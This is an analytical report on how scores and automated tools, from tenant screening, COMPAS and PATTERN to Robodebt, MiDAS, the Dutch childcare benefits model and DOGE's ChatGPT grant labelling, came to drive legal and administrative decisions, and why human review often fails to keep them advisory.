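Landlords can use credit data to automate tenant screening. SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, sold landlords a score from 200 to 800 that drew on credit history, bankruptcies, past-due accounts and evictions. The landlord chose a minimum score, and SafeRent returned a verdict of accept, decline or accept with conditions. According to the lawsuit that Mary Louis and Monica Douglas brought in Massachusetts, landlords could not change the formula and chose the minimum without knowing how SafeRent calculated the score.

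Louis had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that covered about 69% of her rent. SafeRent's score did not account for vouchers, although the housing authority pays its share directly to the landlord. When the score led the management company to reject her, Louis offered references from landlords and employers. The company replied that it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". Another management company using the same product did accept an appeal. It had turned Douglas down after a SafeRent screening, but reversed its decision when a local housing group helped her appeal.

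SafeRent argued that it could not be liable for discrimination because landlords made the housing decisions. Kelley (2023), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, rejected that argument. The judge held that the Fair Housing Act is not limited to those who make the final decision, and that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that SafeRent "effectively controls" that decision. When deciding a motion to dismiss, a court has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. The EU's highest court dealt with a similar argument from a credit-scoring company in the SCHUFA case.

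Six days earlier, another federal judge had reached a different result after a trial over a different screening product. Bryant (2023), in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*, ruled for the same company, under its former name, on the housing discrimination claims because the plaintiffs had not proved that it denied anyone housing or made housing unavailable. Together, the rulings suggest that a scoring company's liability may depend on evidence of how landlords use its output.

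No court tested that evidence in SafeRent's case, because the parties settled. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including as much as $1.1 million for the plaintiffs' lawyers. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a tenant-screening score, or a recommendation based on a score, for applicants with vouchers unless an outside organisation has found the score valid for voucher holders. Landlords who want a score under SafeRent's ordinary models must certify that the applicant has no voucher. The court gave final approval in November 2024, so these terms still apply in 2026.

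However, the agreement lets SafeRent report an ordinary credit score from FICO or a competitor for applicants with vouchers, as long as it names the source. SafeRent must therefore validate a score designed for renting before showing it, but can show one designed for lending without validating it.

A few cities limit how landlords act on such scores. By 2022 Philadelphia had barred landlords from automatically refusing applicants whose credit scores are below a set number, though landlords there can still look at the scores. Washington, DC, and Minneapolis had banned refusals based solely on a credit score. Wu and Nelson knew of no state or city at that time that had banned or largely restricted tenant credit checks.

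## Risk scores in sentencing and prison release

American judges adopted risk scores from corrections departments. At first, only probation and parole staff used these tools, to decide how closely to supervise someone and what treatment to offer. Northpointe (now equivant) designed COMPAS, one of the best known, to help corrections departments place and manage offenders and plan their treatment. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, reoffending of any kind, and violent reoffending. A separate part covers needs such as housing and addiction treatment.

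Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS as its statewide risk assessment tool in 2012. Presentence reports, which give judges background on a defendant, came to include the COMPAS charts, so the scores reached the courtroom without any change to the tool. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that by 2016 judges in nine states, including Wisconsin and Louisiana, received risk scores at sentencing. As US Attorney General, Eric Holder had supported using risk tools to plan prisoners' return to society but warned against using them in sentencing.

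### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The presentence report included these ratings, along with a caution that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison.

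The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "at high risk to the community", and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his record under supervision, and the risk tools.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for incarceration decisions and that courts should not use it to make them. He added that judges don't know whom the tool compares a defendant with, or even whether those people are from Wisconsin, so they run a serious risk of overestimating the danger the defendant poses. The judge answered that the scores had only corroborated other findings, and that without them the sentence "would have been exactly the same".

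That answer resembles the test of whether a score was advice or a decision, but it is weak evidence. The judge gave it after sentencing, when the decision was under challenge. It also compared the high scores with no scores, so it doesn't show what the judge would have done if COMPAS had given Loomis a low score, such as two. In support of the judge's answer, Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have contested the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS.

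The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). In the court's opinion, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley accepted much of Thompson's criticism. She called risk tools "a poor fit" for setting the length or severity of a sentence, because sentences also serve to punish and deter, and a forecast of reoffending has no bearing on what someone deserves. The court still let judges consider the scores, but not to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score also cannot be the determining factor in whether someone can safely live under supervision in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

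These limits are hard to apply because the court also allowed judges to use low scores to divert people from prison, and to use scores as one factor in assessing whether community supervision would be safe. When a judge is choosing between probation and prison, as Loomis's was, deciding that supervision is unsafe means deciding on prison. One concurring justice tried to clarify the rule by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, and complained that the majority had used the two words interchangeably. Neither opinion explains how an appeal court could tell whether a judge had relied on a score or only considered it.

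equivant, the vendor of COMPAS, welcomed the ruling. Its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* announces in the heading that the court had affirmed COMPAS's use in sentencing, then describes the product as an aid to treatment and supervision decisions. A provider can evidently gain from a new use of its tool without changing the tool's stated purpose.

### Whether the warnings can work

The court also ordered that any presentence report with COMPAS scores must list the limits on their use and caution the judge that:

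- Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret and has not disclosed how it weighs its factors.
- The scores can identify groups at high risk, but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation for Wisconsin.
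- Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing.

The facts of the case give reason to doubt that written warnings will change much. Loomis's report already contained the most important warning, and both the prosecutor and the judge cited the scores anyway. The Wisconsin Supreme Court then treated that warning as evidence that the judge had understood the scores' limits. The judge had not known of the further cautions, but the court held that this didn't matter because the sentence would have been the same. A written warning can therefore help a sentence survive an appeal even if it didn't affect the judge's decision.

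The cautions also do not indicate how far to discount a score. Angwin and colleagues compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. They found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders at almost twice the rate of white defendants, though Northpointe disputes the analysis. A judge who reads in the caution about race that "some studies" have raised questions cannot tell whether to treat a Black defendant's score of eight as an eight or a six.

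An expected rate of disagreement would help more than written cautions. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases, and encouraged them to override it. A court system could compare how often its judges disagree with the score to a figure like that. Another concurring justice wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance in each case, which is harder to do without thinking than attaching a page of cautions. But the same justice admitted that the Wisconsin Supreme Court had struggled to understand COMPAS. At the hearing, the justices repeatedly asked the lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

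Better evidence can make some warnings unnecessary. In California, a 2007 study for the prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. The prison system's final report in 2010 found that the scale for general reoffending met the conventional standard of accuracy, but the scale for violence did not. A local study like this could remove only the warning about validation, and would not make a forecast of reoffending relevant to how much punishment someone deserves.

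### PATTERN and the First Step Act

In the federal prison system, Congress itself attached consequences to a risk score. The First Step Act of December 2018 told the Attorney General to develop a system for assessing every federal prisoner's risk and needs. The risk tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), was released in 2019 and revised in January 2020. Consultants built it from the records of 222,970 people who left federal prison between 2009 and 2015. One scale predicts whether someone will return to federal custody or face a new arrest within three years of release, and another predicts arrest for violence. Men and women have separate versions. The worse of a prisoner's two ratings determines whether the overall category is minimum, low, medium or high.

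The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) lists the points the tool assigned. On the general scale, a man aged 25 or younger received 35 points and a man over 60 received none. Completing eleven or more programmes took off 8 points and completing residential drug treatment took off 6, while a man with no drug problem to begin with got 9 off. Prisoners could therefore lower their scores by their own efforts, but not by enough to offset the points for being young.

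Under the statute, eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of successful participation in programmes. Those whose PATTERN score puts them at minimum or low risk earn 5 more if their risk has not risen over two consecutive assessments. The credits speed up a move to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release (Prison Legal News, *BOP Announces New Conditional Placement Date Calculation*). Congress meant PATTERN to affect when people leave prison, so it was never merely advisory. But Congress did not set the cut-offs between risk categories or define recidivism. Cyphert (2020), in *Reprogramming Recidivism*, describes this omission as a delegation of policy decisions to the Attorney General, who passed them on to the consultants.

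### The memo of March 2020

Attorney General William Barr gave PATTERN another function less than three months after it came into use. In the Justice Department's *Prioritization of Home Confinement As Appropriate in Response to COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), dated 26 March, Barr directed the Bureau of Prisons to move suitable prisoners to home confinement. Officials were to weigh all the circumstances, including age and health, conduct in prison, the offence, and plans for re-entry, but prisoners with a PATTERN rating above minimum would not receive priority.

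| | Extra time credits | Pandemic home confinement |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the rule | Congress | The Attorney General |
| Rating required | Minimum or low | Minimum |
| What the rating brought | 5 more days of credit per 30 days of programmes | Priority for transfer |
| Share of federal prisoners with that rating, November 2020 | 47% | 16% |

The shares are based on the National Institute of Justice's count of 130,669 prisoners. The minimum-risk share may have been somewhat higher in March, before the transfers began.

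Besides changing the threshold, the memo applied PATTERN to a new question. Its developers had tested how well it predicted arrests in the three years after release. Officials now needed to know who would be safe at home under electronic monitoring during an epidemic, and who was most likely to die in prison. PATTERN did not measure medical risk, although its points for age happened to favour older prisoners, whom the virus threatened most.

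On 3 April a coalition of civil-rights groups asked Barr to withdraw the memo. In The Leadership Conference's *The use of the PATTERN risk assessment in prioritizing release* (2020), they objected that pandemic release was "not its intended use" and that nobody had chosen the cut-offs with a pandemic in mind. In the government's sample, 30% of white men but 7% of Black men had a minimum rating. Prisoners had also had almost no time to lower their scores through programmes, which was meant to be the system's purpose. The groups' objection went beyond the change of use, because they wanted the government to stop using all such tools in release decisions.

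They also pointed out that the memo denied priority to people with an 89% chance of avoiding rearrest for three years. If priority determines who goes home, then under the threshold formula, holding back someone with an 11% chance of rearrest makes sense only if releasing a person who is later rearrested is at least eight times as bad as imprisoning someone needlessly. That may be true for a violent crime, but the general scale also counted minor offences, and needless imprisonment had just become much more harmful.

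### Moving cut-offs

Blayne Davis, who was serving a sentence for fraud in a minimum-security camp in Louisiana, had completed more than 30 classes and scored 7 on the scale for violence. A chart the Justice Department published in 2019 classified men who scored 21 or less as minimum risk. But staff told Davis he was low risk, and eventually gave him a different chart on which the limit for minimum risk was 6.

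ProPublica traced that chart to an unpublished draft policy. A Bureau spokesman confirmed that the agency had revised the categories without informing the public, and said that the 2019 report had only been interim. Brandon Garrett, a law professor who studies risk tools, told the reporters, "If you change the cut points, you've effectively changed the instrument." The limit of 6 later appeared in the official tables. Barr's memo was an open decision, but this change is much closer to what Koops means by function creep. Each step looked technical, but Davis lost his priority by a single point because of the memo and a revised chart on the Bureau's internal network.

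By 21 May 2020 the Bureau had moved about 3,050 people to home confinement, or 1.8% of those under its supervision. About 20% of those under its supervision had been at minimum risk under the 2019 cut-offs. Even if everyone who went home came from that group, about ten in eleven of its members were still waiting or had been ruled out on other grounds, so PATTERN's threshold can't have been the only obstacle.

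On 19 May, a federal judge accused officials at Elkton, an Ohio prison with a deadly outbreak, of "thumbing their noses" at Barr's directive and ordered them to consider low-risk prisoners as well. The Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to halt the order. In June, an appeals court set aside the injunction that the order was based on.

The Institute's review then found mistakes in the tool itself. Some were errors in the published points, and correcting them meant reassessing 1,745 people. Others were in the data behind the model, and a provisional version that corrected both kinds put 14,170 people, or 11%, in a different category. The Institute concentrated on the line between low and medium because that line affects time credits. It reasoned that nobody had lost credits because of the errors, since the pandemic had kept prisoners from taking part in programmes. But home confinement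 depended on the line between minimum and low, and by the Institute's own figures 767 people rated low would have been rated minimum in the corrected version. Because the audit was based on the tool's statutory use, it paid little attention to the errors that mattered most for its added use in home confinement decisions.

### The case for reusing the score

Officials also make mistakes without scores. The *Loomis* court noted that much in criminal justice rests on a judge's intuition or an officer's habits. Melissa Hamilton, who studies risk assessment, told NPR's Carrie Johnson in 2022 that PATTERN was "better than gut instinct of very flawed humans". The Bureau also had to choose quickly among well over 100,000 people. Every prisoner already had a PATTERN rating, and a common rule can at least prevent each warden from inventing one. A strict threshold is also easier to defend when the benefit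 may be serving years of a sentence at home rather than earning a few extra days of credit.

These are good reasons to use the score when deciding whose file to read first. If staff can process only a few hundred cases a week, it is sensible to start with the people least likely to reoffend, provided they then review the rest. The reasons are weaker for a cut-off that excludes people altogether. Hamilton compares a score with unaided judgement, but Barr could also have used the same score with a wider threshold, as the Elkton judge did, or given more weight to medical risk.

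### Validation and use since 2022

The Attorney General changed the cut-offs again in April 2022, this time publicly, when the department adopted a corrected version of PATTERN. The change reduced the racial gap in ratings but did not close it. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) followed 40,293 people who had left prison in the 2019 fiscal year. PATTERN gives a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the scale, compared with 50% for random scores.

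Among men who did not reoffend within three years, the general scale had put 41% of Black men and 19% of white men in the two higher-risk categories. Some of that gap can arise because the groups have different rates of rearrest, so the Institute gives more weight to comparing people with equal scores. Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, a larger gap than in earlier years, while Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. On the violence scale, Black men were 4.9 points more likely to reoffend than white men with the same score. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) examined similar questions about accuracy and racial neutrality in a journal article, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*.

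The people in the 2024 review had left prison before PATTERN came into use, and the researchers calculated their scores afterwards. The results therefore support PATTERN as a forecast of rearrest after release, but do not show whether it picked the right people for home confinement in 2020.

The score's statutory use has meanwhile become more important. In May 2025, the Bureau of Prisons (2025) told staff to expand home confinement for people eligible under the First Step Act. *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Bureau had not carried out all risk and needs assessments on time, partly because of technology problems. A late assessment can delay the extra credits, which depend on two consecutive assessments. The Bureau accepted all six of the report's recommendations, and in September 2026 it announced an office to oversee how credits are calculated.

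Prisoners have also challenged their scores in court. In *Tinsley v. Carter*, filed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, Ivoree Tinsley contested the Bureau's practice of not applying earned credits for prisoners whose PATTERN scores are too high. Another prisoner argued that the Bureau had wrongly counted his conviction for illegally possessing a gun as a violent offence, which raised his score and kept him from using his credits. A U.S. District Court denied his petition. The question of how far courts can review such decisions is now before the US Supreme Court. In an August 2026 brief, *Senator Amicus Brief Maxwell v. Dinis*, senators argue that Congress required the Bureau to apply earned credits and meant prisoners to be able to enforce that duty in court.

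## Fraud and compliance flags that became penalties

A risk score such as PATTERN forecasts what someone may do years from now, so nobody can check it at the time of the decision. Fraud and compliance tools mostly concern past events, such as whether a claimant had a job in March or a parent paid the childminder, so officials can usually check a flag against payslips or receipts. Governments in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands nevertheless let flags lead to debts and fines with little or no checking.

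Skipping the check also shifts the burden of proof to the claimant, who must then produce evidence against the debt or lose. A claimant who never answers the agency's letter therefore owes the full amount, when they would have owed nothing if the agency had to prove the debt.

### Robodebt

For years, Australia's welfare agency had compared benefit claims with tax records, and staff treated a mismatch as a reason to look into a case. Under the scheme now known as Robodebt, which began in 2015, the Department of Human Services also used the tax records to calculate debts. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, the scheme was meant to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging".

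Income averaging is simple arithmetic and involves no machine learning. The tax office knew what people had earned over a year or a period of employment, but their benefits depended on their earnings in each fortnight. If recipients did not supply payslips, the department spread the tax figure evenly over the fortnights and charged them for any benefit above what that averaged income would have allowed.

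Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports no earnings and receives $6,500. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight, which would have entitled her to only $50 a fortnight. Averaging her income therefore gives her a debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing. The method would have worked for someone with the same earnings every fortnight, but people who claim unemployment benefits often have irregular earnings.

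Staff had previously been able to request payroll records from employers. The department dropped this check and instead expected recipients to find payslips that could be more than five years old. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's report, estimated that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but averaging could not show who or by how much, so these figures do not give an error rate.

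The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that members of a tribunal that hears benefit appeals repeatedly rejected income averaging. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and they did not bind the department in other cases, so the department could keep averaging incomes after losing a case.

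The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, the same month the Federal Court ruled against it. A class action followed, and The New Daily (2023) put the 2020 settlement at A$1.2 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, with A$112 million in compensation. The government also reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

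In a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, called averaging "patently unreliable" when used without other evidence. A sealed chapter of her report recommended that the police and other bodies investigate individuals. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, the government has since released the chapter, and those investigations are complete.

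### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The state was still recovering from the 2008 financial crisis, and the agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Science, Technology, and Public Policy Program (2024).

MiDAS followed fixed rules. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised the plaintiffs' account of how it worked. When a claimant's information didn't match an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no answer arrived within ten days, it issued a finding of fraud. The plaintiffs also alleged that MiDAS spread earnings evenly over a quarter, the same mistake as in Robodebt.

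Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch in wage records cannot show. A claimant may have misread a form, or an employer may have entered the wrong dates. Someone therefore needed to ask why the records differed, but that check was missing. Michigan could demand a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefits. FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, reported that innocent people were fined tens of thousands of dollars.

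Several error rates for MiDAS are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Cases examined | Share of fraud findings that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Appeals, in a state audit from February 2016 | 92% |
| Findings made by the computer alone, in a review published in December 2016 | 93% |
| All 40,195 findings made by the computer alone, in the agency's fuller review of 2017 | 85% |
| 22,589 findings with some human involvement, in the same review | 44% |

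The first figure, from Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), could be misleading because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. But the second, from the Associated Press (2017), is almost the same and did not depend on appeals. A wrong finding of fraud does not always mean the money was owed to the claimant, who may have made an honest mistake.

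If 85% of the findings were wrong, each had about a 15% chance of being right, as in the earlier example of the benefits office. A flag like that could justify a phone call. The error rate was about half as high, at 44%, when staff were involved, though they may have handled different kinds of cases. That rate is still far too high for a severe penalty.

MiDAS stopped making fraud findings on its own in 2015, when the agency said employees would begin to double-check them. In April 2016 the state auditor found that many people accused in 2014 had not received proper notice and so could not appeal in time. After the December review, Congressman Sander Levin told Michigan Public (2016) that the state should re-examine all its fraud findings, since "we shouldn't have to push it" to give people due process. The state agreed to reforms in 2017 and to a $20 million settlement in 2022, according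 to Bridge Michigan. The wait for that settlement was nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's programme.

Removing fraud controls can also be expensive. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency removed them from MiDAS during the pandemic, and a consultant's review later estimated that Michigan had paid about $8.5 billion in probably fraudulent claims. Criminal gangs were attacking every state's unemployment system at the time, so the missing controls explain only part of that loss. Still, Michigan needed a monitor, and the problems in 2013 came from letting it issue penalties.

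### The Dutch childcare benefits model

From 2013, the benefits department of the Dutch tax office used a machine-learning model to give each application for childcare benefit a risk score between 0 and 1. The model was trained on past correct and incorrect applications, and officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

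One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so parents without it could be more likely to face a check even if their paperwork was no worse than other people's. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax office €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

The model flagged cases for a person to examine and, unlike MiDAS, did not issue penalties itself. But the rules that person applied were harsh. Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and later have to prove what they spent. If they could not document all their costs, or had not paid their own share in full, the tax office often reclaimed the whole year's benefit.

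For example, suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers €10,000 of it. A parent who pays €1,700 of the remaining €2,000 has paid the childminder €11,700 in total. A benefit proportional to that amount would be €9,750, so the parent would owe €250. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent would owe €10,000. Even a perfectly accurate risk model would not have prevented this, because the process lacked a check on whether the repayment was proportionate.

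In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a Dutch parliamentary inquiry criticised ministers, tax officials, the parliament that passed the strict law, and the administrative courts that upheld the harsh reading of it for years. The highest administrative court had abandoned that reading in October 2019. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and was still working through their compensation. They include parents the model never selected. In 2014, for instance, the tax office stopped payments to hundreds of families because it suspected the childminding agency they used.

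### DOGE and the humanities grants

In 2025 the US government used language models in a similar role. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a team that President Trump set up in January to cut federal spending. In early April it cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. The fullest account is *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* by McMahon (2026), the federal judge who heard the resulting lawsuits.

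NEH staff first rated grants awarded since January 2021 as low, medium, high or "not applicable" for their connection to subjects such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Their list was an inventory and did not end any grants by itself. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took it over. Neither had experience with grants or the humanities.

Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted short project descriptions into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it.

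The words "at all" set a very low threshold. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and for a plan to digitise old medical books with paper flaps. Its explanation for the second was that the plan would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts". It also answered yes for discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a project in which veterans and residents of West Texas would read war literature.

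Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the spreadsheets used to choose grants for cancellation. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had read each grant's description, amount and remaining balance, but not the applications or project websites. NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose explanations showed no link to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. They listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 grants awarded under President Biden survived.

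DOGE wrote and sent the letters to grant holders under McDonald's name. The letters referred to the agency's new priorities and did not mention a DEI label. When the grant holders sued, the government first produced 27 documents, none of which showed that anyone had used AI. ChatGPT's role emerged only after the court ordered the government to produce more documents, and it turned over about 3,700. Until then, scholars could not contest the label because they had no way of knowing it existed.

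### What the courts have held

In July 2025 the court suspended the cancellations while the case was pending and barred NEH from giving the money to others, but it did not order the agency to pay the grants, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

In the final ruling, on 7 May 2026, McMahon held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment by punishing viewpoints, violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and lacked any legal authority, because Congress had never given DOGE power over NEH grants. The government argued that DOGE had only advised NEH. McMahon concluded that DOGE had made the decisions, since it had drawn up the lists, rejected the chairman's requests and sent the letters.

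The government also could not blame ChatGPT for the discrimination. McMahon wrote that when officials adopt a model's classifications as part of an official action, those classifications become the government's own. *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants Terminated*, a commentary by the law firm Feldesman, quotes her description of ChatGPT as "the Government's chosen instrument". The ruling does not forbid agencies from using language models, and the same cancellations would have been unlawful if Fox had written every explanation himself.

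McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters and told it not to end the grants again on the same grounds, but did not require immediate payment. The case is now before the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court (Constitutional Accountability Center, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*). The plaintiffs have a separate appeal there over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, according to ACLS (2026), one of the plaintiffs. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a related dispute over cancelled grants to University of California researchers (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*), but that refusal sets no precedent on the NEH grants.

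### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

DOGE also used a language model to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to former soldiers. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, wrote a program that labelled contracts "munchable" if the department could supposedly do without them. The Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* shows that the prompt instructed the model to identify who each contract was with, what it provided and who benefited. The prompt also instructed the model to protect systems that directly supported patient care.

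The prompt was more detailed than Fox's, but the program still made large mistakes. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000, according to Truthout, which republished ProPublica's investigation. It also labelled many audit and compliance contracts munchable. In ProPublica's example, the model described one such service as "essential" to accurate medical records and billing but still recommended cancelling it.

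Lavingia told ProPublica that no contract ended "without human review". That may be true, but VA employees said the process was so opaque that they could not see who made the final decisions. According to the AI Incident Database, some had only hours to defend a contract in a few short sentences. ProPublica found that more than 2,000 contracts were on the munchable list and that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them by June 2025. Without records like those in the NEH case, it is impossible to say how many of those cancellations the label caused. Two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

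### Where the burden of proof went

| Case | Type of tool | Who had to prove what | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed arithmetic | Recipients had to disprove a debt with old payslips | About four years until averaging stopped |
| MiDAS | Fixed rules | Claimants had to rebut an accusation of fraud, sometimes without having seen it | About two years until staff checked findings; nearly nine until the settlement |
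| Dutch childcare benefits | Machine learning to select cases, officials to decide them | Parents had to document all their costs | Six years until the court changed course; compensation unfinished in 2025 |
| NEH grants | Language model, keyword searches and staff ratings | Grant holders had no chance to respond before cancellation | Under four months until a temporary order; 13 until the final ruling, now under appeal |

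In Australia the burden of proof shifted without any change in the law. The government still had to establish that a debt existed, but the department treated a recipient's silence as proof. In the Netherlands the law required parents to prove their costs, which helps explain why courts accepted the recoveries for so long. At the VA the burden shifted to the government's own employees, who had to justify keeping a contract before anyone had shown that the department could do without it.

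Asking claimants for evidence can be reasonable, because they know when they worked and often have the payslips, and an agency with millions of claims can't call every employer. But the request works only if the claimant receives it, the documents still exist, and a missed deadline leads to something reversible, such as a paused payment.

Failure to reply is also weak evidence of guilt. Suppose the benefits office in the earlier example writes to all 585 claimants it flagged, of whom 90 are guilty and 495 innocent. If 90% of the guilty and 60% of the innocent fail to reply, that leaves 81 guilty and 297 innocent people who didn't respond. Among them, the chance of guilt has risen from 15% to only 21%, and an office that fined them all would punish almost four innocent people for each guilty one.

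### How much harm came from the tool

In Australia, a better policy would have prevented most of the harm, even with the same tool. Tax mismatches are a sensible way to choose which cases to examine, and staff had used them that way before. Automation mattered because it increased the scale. Staff had previously examined about 20,000 mismatches a year, and by late 2016 the department was sending about that many letters a week. Officials also chose to continue the scheme, and the Royal Commission heard that they had ignored advice about its legality.

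For MiDAS, the blame is more evenly divided. Its rules produced very unreliable accusations, and better rules could have produced fewer of them, but the state also chose to attach a severe penalty to them and sent notices that many people never saw. In the Netherlands, the recovery policy accounts for most of the financial damage, because a parent picked at random would have faced the same demand for €10,000. The model made some parents more likely than others to face that demand, and its use of nationality was wrong in itself.

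A more accurate language model would probably have saved few of the humanities grants. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep, so a "yes" from ChatGPT could be enough to end a grant. But DOGE also cancelled grants simply because they dated from the Biden years, so a "no" gave little protection. When McMahon certified the lawsuit as a class action, she created a separate subclass for people whose grants DOGE had ended without marking the grants as DEI.

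## Why human review often fails to keep a score advisory

Michigan's fraud findings were often wrong even when staff helped make them. Many government policies still rely on a human reviewer to catch a tool's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, sorted 41 of these policies into three types. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

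Green argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies assign them, so the policies make poor tools seem legitimate and shift the blame when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a face-recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green also finds a contradiction in *Loomis*, where the court wanted risk scores to improve sentencing but accepted this one because it had not changed the sentence.

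### How agreement becomes routine

Sometimes a reviewer lacks the time to disagree. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

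Even reviewers who have enough time can get into the habit of agreeing. Suppose a tool is right in 95 of 100 cases and a proper check takes 15 minutes. A reviewer who checks every case will work for five hours, on average, to find one error, while a reviewer who approves everything without checking will still be right 95% of the time. Psychologists call this kind of deference automation bias. People miss problems that the tool did not flag, or act on a false flag despite evidence against it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

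Disagreeing with a score can also take more effort than agreeing with it. Child-protection hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, workers need a supervisor's approval to close a report with a very high score, but not to send it for investigation.

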